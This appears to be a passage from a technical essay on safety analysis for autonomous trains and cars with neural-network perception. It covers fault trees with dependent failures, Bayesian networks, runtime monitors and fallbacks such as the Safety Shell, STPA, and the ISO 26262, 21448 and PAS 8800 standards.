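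Wiesbrock describes how to build such classes for automatic trains from properties of the track, signals, weather and other traffic. There are too many combinations to assign each a probability by hand, so the modeller specifies how often each property occurs and how some properties depend on others, and a program calculates the probability of each combination. Engineers can also reweight old test results to match these probabilities, as in the cats and dogs example.

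Ideally, the modeller keeps splitting the classes until the network is equally likely to fail on any sample from the same class. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model of the situations is better than none. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) discusses a similar proposal from 2022, in which engineers would divide the operating conditions into very small domains, then check that the training data cover each one and that the network performs well in it.

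Testing many small classes takes a lot of data. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of light, ten types of obstacle and three types of track make 600 classes. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in a class is below 1%, a team needs about 300 independent images from that class without a miss, or about 180,000 images for all 600 classes. The list of classes may also be incomplete, for the same reasons that a list of failure modes may be.

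The average miss rate can hide a higher rate for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million people with dark skin, which is twice the limit. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit. Wiesbrock's remedy is to apply the limit to each group separately.

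### From missed scans to a crash

A miss in one camera image or laser scan rarely causes an accident by itself. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the two by splitting the probability of a crash into three factors:

1. how often the car is in a situation where a perception error could cause a crash
2. how often the detector makes a dangerous pattern of errors in that situation
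3. how often that pattern leads to a crash

They then split the second factor by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded streets.

In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A neural network looks for the stopped car in ten laser scans per second. The moving car's tracking program drops an object only after the network has missed it in nine scans in a row. The researchers used physics and simulation to work out that losing about half a second of braking, or five scans, could then cause a collision. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed scans, out of at most 55 during the approach.

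They measured the miss rate on public driving data from a German city and added a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test scans | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with the margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

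The weighted total is about 1 dangerous pattern in 10,000 approaches, and Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that each one ends in a crash. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of it. The network did slightly better in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones, so their high figure comes from having only 67 crowded scans to test. The team could reduce it a good deal by collecting more scans of crowded streets, without changing the network.

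The fault tree gives a final probability of 2.2 in 10 million per scan, and there are ten scans every second. This small probability amounts to a crash about every 5,000 kilometres, under the paper's assumption of one approach to an obstacle every 500 metres. The true rate is probably much lower because the paper uses cautious values at several steps. Readers need to know whether a probability is per scan, per obstacle or per hour before comparing it with another.

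The calculation of 14 misses in 55 also assumes that the misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this is wrong for unusual cars, since a network that misses one in the first scan will probably keep missing it. If 1 stopped car in 1,000 is so unusual that the network misses it in every scan, such cars alone cause a crash on 1 approach in 1,000, ten times the calculated total. They suggest treating unusual cars as a separate class with its own formula, which would work for types of car that engineers already know the network tends to miss.

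For situations missing from their list, they suggest using a US classification of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. The remaining 0.6% could serve as an estimate of the unlisted risk, much like NASA's 5% for amplifiers. As they note, this assumes that data on crashes by human drivers also apply to automated cars. However, automated cars can make errors that human drivers seldom make, such as mistaking the moon for a traffic light.

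### The freight train's fault tree

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska put such error rates into a complete fault tree for a driverless freight train. The top event is that the detection system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set a target of at most 1 such failure in 10 million hours, which corresponds to SIL 3, the second strictest of four safety integrity levels. Earlier railway studies had considered this level strict enough because freight train collisions endanger fewer people than passenger train collisions.

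The basic unit of the design is a module with two channels, each with its own camera. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network. A device called a voter compares their answers and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. Leaving out most of the hardware, the fault tree for one module is

$$T = (C \cdot N) + (D \cdot V) + W.$$

Here $C$ means that the conventional channel misses the obstacle, $N$ that the network misses it, $D$ that the channels disagree, $V$ that the voter handles the disagreement wrongly, and $W$ that the voter reports a clear track when both channels have detected the obstacle.

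Gleirscher and colleagues assume that strict development methods have removed all design faults from the hardware and the ordinary software. The remaining causes of failure are random hardware faults and obstacles that the two channels fail to recognise. They model a processing cycle as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move between them. From this model they calculate how the module's failure probability depends on the two channels' error rates.

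They assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published results suggested that neither conventional methods nor neural networks could yet get below 2%, and Peleska and colleagues later added that railway experts had found the model's estimates plausible. With 4% for each channel, a module fails on 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of demands. The researchers observe that sensor and voter faults hardly affect the result, so it comes almost entirely from the AND gate in $C \cdot N$.

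They also assumed that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions such as fog that degrade the images, twice every 24 hours. A single module therefore fails at a rate of

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016 \approx 0.00013 \text{ per hour},$$

about 1,300 times the target. The preprint of June 2023 gives 0.00006 here, which is an arithmetical slip. Peleska and colleagues gave the correct figure in their technical report that December. The slip doesn't affect the final result, because the single-module rate isn't used to calculate it.

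The full system has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. It therefore hits an undetected obstacle only if all six channels miss it:

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}.$$

This is 3.4 failures in 10 billion hours, about 290 times better than the target. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that regulators could already certify such a system for freight trains at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras as the only sensors.

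The abstract of the published version of *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (October 2023) draws essentially the same conclusion. The December report does too, but adds that trains carrying dangerous goods would still need a driver in control or supervising, and that two modules would fall slightly short of the target. By the same formula, two modules would fail about twice as often as allowed.

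The design could also cause frequent false stops. In the December report's example, each channel processes ten images per second, so six channels process 216,000 images per hour. If each channel raised a false alarm on 1 image in a million, the train would brake unnecessarily about every five hours, unless the designers filtered out brief alarms. Once the channels improve, Peleska and colleagues would prefer to accept the answer that two of the three modules agree on. By my calculation, each channel would then have to miss no more than about 2.5% of obstacles.

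With all three modules required to agree, even mediocre detectors can meet the target under this formula. If every channel missed 1 obstacle in 10, the calculated failure rate would be only 0.8 per 10 million hours. The rate is this low because the calculation multiplies six error rates together, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

### Different pixels, same misses

The case for independent hardware failures is good because the channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect both cameras, but expect at least one channel to detect the problem and stop the train. A channel could detect fog from a run of images with no visible shapes. This may not work in thin fog, when the rails are still visible but a person in a grey coat is not.

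To show that the two image-processing methods also fail independently, they propose a test with four steps:

1. Engineers give both channels the same images.
2. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that each channel needed to reach its answer.
3. A chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. It compares how often each combination occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated.
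4. If they are related, the engineers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. Otherwise, they treat the channels' misses as independent and multiply the error rates.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. Suppose each channel relies on either the upper or the lower part of an obstacle, and engineers test both channels on 10,000 obstacle images:

| First channel relies on | Second channel relies on | Images | Dim images, missed by both |
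|---|---|---|---|
| Upper part | Upper part | 2,500 | 100 |
| Upper part | Lower part | 2,500 | 100 |
| Lower part | Upper part | 2,500 | 100 |
| Lower part | Lower part | 2,500 | 100 |

The part the first channel relies on is independent of the part the second relies on, so the chi-squared test finds no relationship. But both channels miss the same 400 dim images and no others, so the pair has the same 4% error rate as each channel alone, while the product rule gives 0.16%. A person in dark clothes at dusk has dark legs and a dark head, so having one channel look at the legs and the other at the head doesn't help much.

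The test can also find a relationship where there is no problem. When a fallen tree lies on the left of the image, two good detectors will both rely on pixels on the left. Peleska and colleagues also require evidence that a network bases its answers on the part of the image showing the obstacle. Two channels that both meet this requirement will probably fail the independence test.

The pixel test could still help find a shared shortcut, such as two channels that both rely on an obstacle's shadow. But even for pixels, failing to find a relationship doesn't prove there is none, especially with a small set of images.

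A more direct test is to count how often both channels miss the same obstacle. In 10,000 independent obstacle images, two channels with 4% error rates would both miss about 16 if they fail independently, and about 246 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. A team with enough labelled images could easily tell these apart and so measure the dependence within a module instead of inferring it from pixels.

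Measuring the dependence between modules is much harder. At two events a day, meeting the target means that all three modules can fail together on only about 1.2 events in a million. To show this directly with 95% confidence, the team would need about 2.5 million independent events without a joint failure. A single train would take over 3,000 years to encounter that many. A thousand trains with drivers on board could do it in about three and a half years, if the events were independent and nobody changed the detectors during that time.

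### The calculation with dependent failures

Only the assumption about dependence changes in the following table. Every channel still has a 4% error rate, and there are still two events a day. The target, in the table's units, is 100 failures per billion hours.

| How the channels fail | Failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| All six independently | 0.34 |
| Each misses 2% in daylight and 10% in the dark, otherwise independently | 21 |
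| With an error correlation of 0.6 within each module, but independently between modules | 1,200 |
| Independently within each module, but the modules share 1% of their failures | 1,300 |
| Each misses 40% of the hardest tenth of obstacles and none of the rest | 34,000 |

The second row uses the mostly daytime line from the earlier example. Darkness makes obstacles harder for every channel to detect at once, which raises the failure rate about sixtyfold. The system still meets the target, so the design can tolerate some dependence between channel failures.

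In the third row, each module fails on 0.04² + 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.025 of events instead of 0.0016. The system then fails about 12 times as often as the target allows, even though the three modules are independent. The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, taken from Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments with small networks on letters and tiny photographs. A network paired with conventional image processing might have a lower correlation. With independent modules, the system would meet the target at any correlation up to about 0.23.

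The fourth row applies a beta factor to whole modules. If the three modules share a fraction $\beta$ of their failures, these shared failures alone occur at a rate of

$$\beta \times \frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016 \approx 0.00013\,\beta \text{ per hour}.$$

The system misses its target once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.075%, or 1 module failure in 1,300. A $\beta$ of 1% gives 1.3 failures per million hours, 13 times the target. NASA's designers assumed 1% for their container seals even though they had deliberately made the seals different, so 1% is hardly pessimistic for three camera systems looking at the same track. Even if each channel missed only 2% of obstacles, the best that Gleirscher and colleagues thought possible at the time, a $\beta$ of 1% would still give more than three times the target rate.

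The last row uses the hard images from the discussion of Eckhardt and Lee's model. The six channels fail independently given the obstacle, but the system fails 340 times as often as the target allows and 100,000 times as often as in the first row. Real obstacles may not vary this much in difficulty. But the 4% average is the same in every row, so an analyst who knows only the average can't tell which row applies.

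### What the railway standards allow

Gleirscher and colleagues themselves point out that under EN 50129, the European railway standard for safety-related electronics, designers may use redundancy to make a system fail-safe only against random hardware faults. That excludes failures caused by imperfect training, which account for almost all of the detector's calculated failures. They therefore propose certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, which does allow for such failures. But that standard sets no numerical targets, so certification under it would leave open whether 4% per channel justifies 3.4 failures in 10 billion hours.

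They still use EN 50129 for one step of the argument. The standard exempts designers from detecting triple faults if each module's failure rate is low enough, and they apply this exemption to their three modules. The exemption makes sense for random hardware faults, because three separate faults are unlikely to occur together. An obstacle that defeats all three modules is a single event, so that reasoning doesn't apply to it.

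Later railway standards haven't resolved the question. Thomas and Conrad report that EN 50716, the 2023 software standard, mentions AI but gives no guidance on when engineers may use it or how to certify it. They also found that experts disagree about the right target, with published analyses assigning automated driving functions levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3. The German research project safe.trAIn, which studied a driverless regional train, considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate.

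The choice of target makes a large difference. At two events a day, 1 failure in 10 million hours means missing about 1 obstacle in 830,000, while the safe.trAIn figure allows 1 in 100. The worst row of the table corresponds to about 1 missed obstacle in 2,400, so the freight train's three modules would meet the 1% target under every assumption listed. A team could also check that target directly, without multiplying probabilities, by testing about 300 independent obstacles with no misses. The two targets come from different studies of different trains, so the easier one can't simply replace the stricter one.

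One argument for an easier target is that human drivers also have trouble avoiding obstacles. According to a study that Thomas and Conrad cite, drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions even in good visibility. But this is partly because trains take so long to stop, which limits an automatic detector too.

A 1% limit on the average also does not specify which obstacles make up the 1%. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report that safe.trAIn could not show that its detector was reliable in corner cases, the rare and difficult situations within its operating conditions. Engineers would first need a way to identify those situations, then show that the network handles them well enough.

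## Modelling the dependence, or containing the model

Engineers respond to these difficulties in two main ways. One is to keep the fault tree but stop assuming that failures are independent. The other is to accept that the network will sometimes fail, enter its failure in the tree as a single basic event, and surround the network with simpler parts that can prevent its errors from doing harm.

### Fault trees with dependent failures

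A fault tree can do without the product rule. Tolo and Andrews, in *Fault Tree analysis including component dependencies*, use a table of joint probabilities wherever basic events depend on each other. Their example system has ten components, including two that share a load, so when one fails the other has to work harder. The table for that pair is:

| | Second works | Second fails |
|---|---|---|
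| First works | 91.8% | 3.5% |
| First fails | 3.5% | 1.2% |

Each component fails with a probability of 4.7%. The product rule would give 0.22% for both failing, but the table gives 1.18%, about five times as much. If the first component has failed, the second fails with a probability of 25%.

Dependence can also make a joint failure less likely. For another pair in the same system, the product rule gives 0.21% and the table gives 0.08%. This could happen if a maintenance crew inspects both components whenever one breaks down.

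To calculate the probability of the top event, a program converts the tree into a binary decision diagram. The diagram goes through the components one at a time and branches on whether each has failed, until the outcome for the system is settled. No two paths through the diagram can occur together, so the program can add their probabilities without error. The probability of one path is

$$q(\text{path}) = \prod_{\text{independent } i} q(X_i) \;\times \prod_{\text{groups } g} q_g,$$

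where $q_g$ is the joint probability of the states that the path requires in dependent group $g$. The ten-component system has 45 paths to failure, with a total probability of 1.1%. Large trees can have too many paths to calculate. The program can then drop every path below a small threshold, and the error is at most the number of dropped paths times the threshold.

In a later paper, *Modelling complexity in system safety*, Tolo and Andrews (2025) extend the method to dependence between whole branches of a tree and between separate trees. They take the joint probabilities from experiments or calculate them with a supporting model, such as a Markov model that follows components as they fail, take on extra load and are repaired. An engineer can build such a model for pumps because the effects of extra load on a pump are well understood.

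Nobody has a similar model of why two networks miss the same cyclist, so for networks the table has to come from tests. For two detectors with the 4% error rate from the freight train example and a correlation of 0.6, the table would show that, of 10,000 obstacles, both detectors missed 246, only the first missed 154, only the second missed 154, and neither missed 9,446. An analyst could put these figures into the fault tree without knowing why the detectors fail together.

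### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents the reasons for dependence as well as its size. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. (It isn't a neural network, despite the name.) The simplest example in Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, has two variables, with an arrow from the amount of light on an object to whether a camera-based detector finds it. With the earlier figures for a train's detector in daylight and in the dark, the tables are:

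| Light | How often | Detector misses | Detector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 75% | 2% | 98% |
| Poor | 25% | 10% | 90% |

The overall miss rate is again 4%, but the analyst can now also reason backwards from a miss to its likely cause:

$$P(\text{poor light} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.10}{0.04} = 62.5\%.$$

The analyst can then add a second detector with the same table and its own arrow from the light. If the two detectors are independent once the light is known, the share of objects that both miss is 0.75 × 0.02² + 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.28%, compared with 0.16% under the product rule. The dependence follows from the shared cause, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it separately.

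Gansch and colleagues point out two other advantages over a fault tree. A variable can have more than two values, so an object can be mostly, partly or not at all hidden. A cause can also make a failure more likely without making it certain, which suits a detector that finds some objects in poor light and misses others.

The direction of the arrows matters when engineers want to fix something. In one of the paper's examples, the weather affects both the light and the detector. Bright images go with better detection, so an engineer might decide to brighten every image before the detector processes it. But the bright images did well because of the weather that came with them, and extra brightness by itself made detection worse. The two quantities are

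$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{bright}) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{bright})\,P(\text{miss} \mid \text{bright}, w),$$

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{do(bright)}) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{miss} \mid \text{bright}, w),$$

where $w$ is the weather and "do" means that someone sets the brightness deliberately. The first describes images that happen to be bright, and the second describes what happens if engineers brighten them all. In the example, shifting images towards high brightness raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

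Gansch and colleagues then compared a fault tree and a Bayesian network for the same perception system, using invented but realistic data. The system has two sensors, and small objects, hidden objects, dense traffic and distant objects can each cause trouble. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. In the Bayesian network, an object is more likely to be hidden if traffic is dense or the object is small. The conditions were ranked by a standard measure of how much each affects the top event. Hidden objects came third in the fault tree and first in the Bayesian network, so a team that relied on the fault tree would have worked on the wrong problem first.

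Bayesian networks can also give results that are easy to misread. Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, converted a fault tree for failed object detection into a Bayesian network. Given a failure, the probability was 58.72% that something had hidden the object and 45.76% that the weather was bad. The two add up to more than 100% because both can be true. Dai describes hidden objects and bad weather as the most significant contributors to detection failures. But if objects were partly hidden 55% of the time overall, a figure of 58.72% would mean that being hidden made little difference to whether they were detected.

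### A fault tree for a rover

Marc Zeller, an engineer at Siemens, extended fault trees to cover cases where nothing has broken but the system still isn't good enough. He started from the component fault tree, which gives each component its own small tree. This tree connects failures arriving at the component's inputs, and failures starting inside it, to failures at its outputs. An analyst can then join the small trees in the same way the components are connected.

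Zeller's Component Fault and Deficiency Tree adds a new kind of event, the deficiency, which *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* defines as a weakness combined with a condition that triggers it. One deficiency would be that the network has trouble with dark clothes and a pedestrian in a dark coat is crossing at dusk. This event can go under the same OR gate as the camera losing power, since either can cause the system to miss a pedestrian.

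*PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) describes the case study, a self-driving toy vehicle. A person drives the rover by remote control, but it slows down or brakes if it detects an obstacle, overriding the driver if necessary. Front and back sensors measure the distance to nearby objects. A neural network uses a front camera to detect pedestrians and traffic signs, and a sensor fusion component combines the results. A planner then works out speed and turning limits, which a second control unit applies to the motors.

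The analysis has two top events, a collision and an unintended stop. Zeller built a tree for every physical component from the sensors to the motors, linked the trees to the existing design model, and looked for minimal cut sets. One set might contain a broken distance sensor and a network that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat. A cut set with one event would mean the rover needs another safeguard.

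This is a sensible way to find gaps in the design around a network. Different experts can write the trees for different components, and later projects can reuse them. But Zeller's conclusion that the method can show all risks have been mitigated is too strong, because a cut set can contain only deficiencies that somebody has thought of. The method also still treats the neural network as a single component, with its weaknesses written in by hand.

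The rover analysis has no probabilities. Zeller reports that no method exists yet for quantifying deficiencies, and suggests Bayesian networks as a possible approach. He also questions whether it is always right to combine a weakness and its trigger in one event. Keeping them separate would make it easier to see that one trigger, such as fog, activates weaknesses in several components.

### The data these methods need

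All these methods replace the assumption of independence with information about how the events depend on each other, which someone has to supply. A full joint probability table for $k$ binary events has $2^k - 1$ free entries, or 63 for the freight train's six channels. The most important entry is the probability that all six miss the same obstacle, which is also the hardest to measure because that event is the rarest.

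A Bayesian network needs far fewer numbers. With light as the only shared cause, six detectors need 13: one for how often the light is poor, and two miss rates for each detector, one in good light and one in poor. The saving depends on the assumption that the detectors fail independently once the light is known. If fog also affects all six and the model omits it, the calculated risk will be too low. Adding fog corrects that error but not those from other missing causes, and the analyst can't add a variable for whatever makes an unfamiliar object hard to recognise until somebody has identified that cause.

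Analysts can check for missing causes by comparing the model's predictions with how often pairs of detectors fail together. If two detectors miss the same object 2% of the time when the model predicts 0.28%, the model is missing a cause. As with the freight train, this comparison is practical for pairs but not for all six channels at once.

### Putting a monitor around the network

The second reply avoids much of this modelling by treating the network as a single component. The National Academies note that an image classifier gets 97.0% of the pictures right on ImageNet, a standard test collection, whereas safety-critical systems are commonly required to have an error rate of 1 in a billion. They conclude that existing machine learning methods can't close this gap alone, so engineers have to design a system that is safer than its learned components.

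The comparison is rough because the 97.0% figure is cited from a 2019 paper, and targets of 1 in a billion usually apply to an hour of operation, not a single picture. But the two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

In the simplest design, a monitor checks each action that the network proposes. If the monitor finds the action dangerous, it hands control to a fallback, such as emergency braking. Let $N$ mean that the network proposes something dangerous, $M$ that the monitor doesn't notice, and $F$ that the fallback doesn't work. The fault tree is

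$$T = N \cdot (M + F), \qquad P(T) \lesssim P(N)\,\big[P(M \mid N) + P(F \mid N)\big].$$

Suppose the network proposes a dangerous action in 1 situation in 1,000, the monitor misses 1 such proposal in 1,000, and the brakes fail 1 time in 100,000. The system then fails in about 1 situation in a million. If the monitor instead misses half of the dangerous proposals because it tends to make the same mistakes as the network, the system fails in about 1 situation in 2,000.

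The tree still has an AND gate, so the analyst still needs a conditional probability, but this can be easier to establish for a monitor than for a second neural network. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1 dangerous proposal in 1,000, engineers need to test it on about 3,000 dangerous proposals without a miss. They can write these proposals themselves and feed them to the monitor. Waiting for the network to make them would take 3 million situations, as many as testing the whole system directly. If the monitor only compares distances and speeds with a formula, engineers may even be able to prove that it catches every dangerous proposal, provided that its measurements are right.

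### The Safety Shell

Monitors matter because most problems in automated driving don't come from broken parts. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of cases where test drivers had to take over from an automated system. The study attributed 14% of these cases to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies, which are limits in a system's abilities that show up in particular circumstances.

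Hanselaar and colleagues compared several designs in simulation. In all of them, a driving channel has a world model, which is its picture of the surrounding objects and their likely movements, and most channels also have a planner that chooses a path. The designs differ in what they add to the main channel:

- **Monitor and braking.** A second world model checks the planned path, and the car makes an emergency stop if the path looks dangerous.
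- **Fused world model.** The planner may use only space that both world models show as free.
- **Distance rules.** Two extra world models check that the car keeps a safe distance from other objects, and the car has to brake or make a limited steering correction if it doesn't.
- **Safety Shell.** Two or three complete channels each plan a path, and the car compares every path with every world model. It switches channels if the current path is dangerous, and brakes hard only if no channel offers a safe alternative.

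The Safety Shell also has to determine when to switch channels. Many disagreements disappear within a moment, so switching at the first one would make the ride jerky. The arbiter, which selects the channel, therefore calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can continue on its current path and still avoid the danger by emergency braking.

In one test, a pedestrian was about to step into the road. The first channel wrongly placed the pedestrian far from the road, while the second had the right position and predicted a collision. The car had 1.6 seconds left to act, and the second channel was set to take over at 1.5 seconds, so the first kept control for another tenth of a second in case it corrected itself. It didn't, so the second channel took over and avoided the pedestrian without an emergency stop.

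The researchers ran tests at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. In two of them, a channel failed to detect either a pedestrian walking in the car's lane or an oncoming car at a junction:

| Design | Crashes, one channel misses the object | Trips completed | Crashes, two channels miss it | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor and braking | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
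| Fused world model | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Distance rules, three world models | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The single channel appears under "two channels" only for comparison. When one channel missed the object, every design with a second world model prevented every crash. When both of the first two channels missed it, only the designs with a third world model did. A simple monitor therefore protected people as well as the Safety Shell did when only one channel failed, but with the monitor the car couldn't finish its trip.

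When one channel missed a pedestrian ahead and the other missed a car in the next lane, the two together still had all the information they needed, and no design with at least two channels crashed. Dangerous planning was also easier to contain than poor perception. When both planners chose a dangerous path but the world models were correct, the monitor-and-braking design still avoided every crash.

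The designs differed more clearly in their response to false alarms. When the second channel falsely detected a pedestrian in the lane, the simple monitor made the car brake at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can. The Safety Shell's average peak braking was only 0.2 m/s², because another channel could plan a path around the nonexistent pedestrian. Sudden stops are uncomfortable and can cause rear-end collisions.

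The researchers decided in advance which channels would fail in each test, which is why so many of the results are exactly 0% or 100%. The tests are good evidence that the switching logic works, but they don't show how often two real channels would miss the same pedestrian. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap, and they warn against generalising from ten scenarios to all driving.

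### When containment works

A monitor and fallback can make a system safe only if the system can reach a safe state in time. A freight train can usually brake to a halt, and a warehouse robot can simply stop. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that it is not safe for a car to stop in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. They therefore want a fallback that can continue driving, but this is much harder to verify than a brake.

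The monitor must also detect danger without relying on the network. In some designs, the monitor checks the planned path against the main channel's own world model. It can catch a badly chosen path, but it can't detect a pedestrian the main channel has missed, because the pedestrian is absent from that model. The same limit applies to planners with a mathematical guarantee of safety, because the guarantee covers only the objects in their input.

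Some proposed monitors are themselves learned components. The National Academies recommend that each learned component have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. They also discuss detectors that check whether the system is still in its intended conditions, and they acknowledge weaknesses in both types. A classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart, so it may not distinguish a new object from a familiar one if they differ only in other features. Engineers can test a novelty detector on held-back examples, but they can't check before deployment whether those examples resemble the unexpected inputs that come later.

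Finally, the monitor's errors must not be too strongly correlated with the network's. As with redundant channels, radar is a better check on a camera network than a second camera network trained on the same images, but engineers still have to estimate the remaining dependence from data or assume a value for it, for example with a beta factor.

False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. A monitor that stops the car for every shadow can catch nearly every danger, but nobody would use the car. The National Academies suggest that when a vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can instead slow down and approach until the system can identify it. This requires the network's confidence to be calibrated, so that predictions it makes with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

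### Unsafe control actions

Before designing a monitor, an analyst needs to know which actions it should prevent. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding them. Nancy Leveson developed it at MIT, long after she and John Knight ran their experiment with 27 programs. Aerospace and car companies use STPA widely, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026).

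STPA starts from control instead of failed parts. The analyst first draws the controllers (both people and software), the commands they send, the equipment that carries them out, and the sensors that report back. For each command, the analyst then considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here they are for a car's braking command:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
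| Giving it causes danger | The car brakes hard for an imaginary pedestrian, and the car behind hits it |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The car starts braking a second too late |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes because the detector loses the pedestrian for a few images |

The analyst turns each one into a constraint on the system, then looks for scenarios that could break it. For the last row, the constraint might be that the car must not release the brakes until it has good evidence that the path is clear. The car could break this constraint even if every part works as designed, because the planner treats a pedestrian it can no longer detect as one who has gone.

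System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits a neural network better than an FMEA of its internal parts, because the analyst only needs to know how the network's output affects the rest of the system. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes one study that used STPA to find hazardous control actions in a lane-keeping system, and another that used it to derive safety requirements for learned perception.

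Unlike a fault tree, STPA has no formula for the probability of a top event, so an analyst can't use it alone to show that a train meets a target of 1 failure in 10 million hours or to calculate whether a second monitor is worth the money. Like other methods, it can also trace a hazard to the network's error and stop there. "The network didn't recognise the pedestrian" is a valid cause of a missing brake command, but STPA can't explain why that happened or predict how often it will happen again. It does provide a constraint that engineers can enforce outside the network.

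### What the standards require

For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, a field known as the safety of the intended functionality. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that in the ISO 21448 model, a functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. For example, if a network has trouble with low sun, that is the insufficiency, and driving into the sunset is the triggering condition.

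According to Gansch and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends STPA together with cause tree analysis (an adaptation of fault tree analysis) and a statistical study of how often triggering conditions occur. The standard leaves engineers considerable freedom, and Dai criticises it for not prescribing specific tools or a way to calculate the probabilities.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show that applying ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the same feature can lead to different assessments of its risk. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly concludes that a road is suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. Under ISO 26262, they gave this hazard the lowest rating, which requires only ordinary quality management, partly because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448,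 they found that the same hazard could cause severe injuries and that the remaining risk needed further assessment.

They then drew a cause tree for the hazard and traced one branch to a hidden problem in what the network had learned, but could trace it no further. As a safeguard outside the network, they required a different kind of sensing to confirm that the car was on a suitable road.

A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers the risk from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements (ISO, 2024). According to the engineering software company Ansys, the clause on safety analysis covers techniques that engineers can apply or adapt, including FMEA, fault trees, STPA and Bayesian networks.

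According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), engineers must carry out a safety analysis of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements. That qualification allows a team to analyse a neural network as a single component if analysing its elements isn't reasonably practicable. For random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults, the team must still follow ISO 26262, where FMEA and fault trees work as usual.

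Hawkins's example is a network that must correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. Engineers derive this figure from the number of missed signs that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles of driving, so they have to convert from signs to frames. If the missed frames are scattered evenly, the car will almost never miss a whole sign. But if they all belong to 1 sign in 20 that the network can't recognise at all, the car will drive past that sign, and the network will still meet the 95% requirement. The same problem arises with the unusual cars that a network misses in every laser scan.

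Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes three uses of AI in safety work: inside a safety function, in designing one, and in equipment that a non-AI safety function protects. The third is the monitor-and-fallback idea. As a technical report, TR 5469 offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

FMEA and fault trees therefore remain in use alongside newer methods. The German car industry association's guide to technical risk analysis, the VDA *TRS Yellow Volume* (2025), lists STPA beside FMEA, fault tree analysis and common cause analysis.

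### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies also count FMEA among the basic tools of safety engineering and note that machine learning researchers generally don't use it. They want the two fields to develop a new engineering discipline together, because neither has a complete method for systems with learned components.

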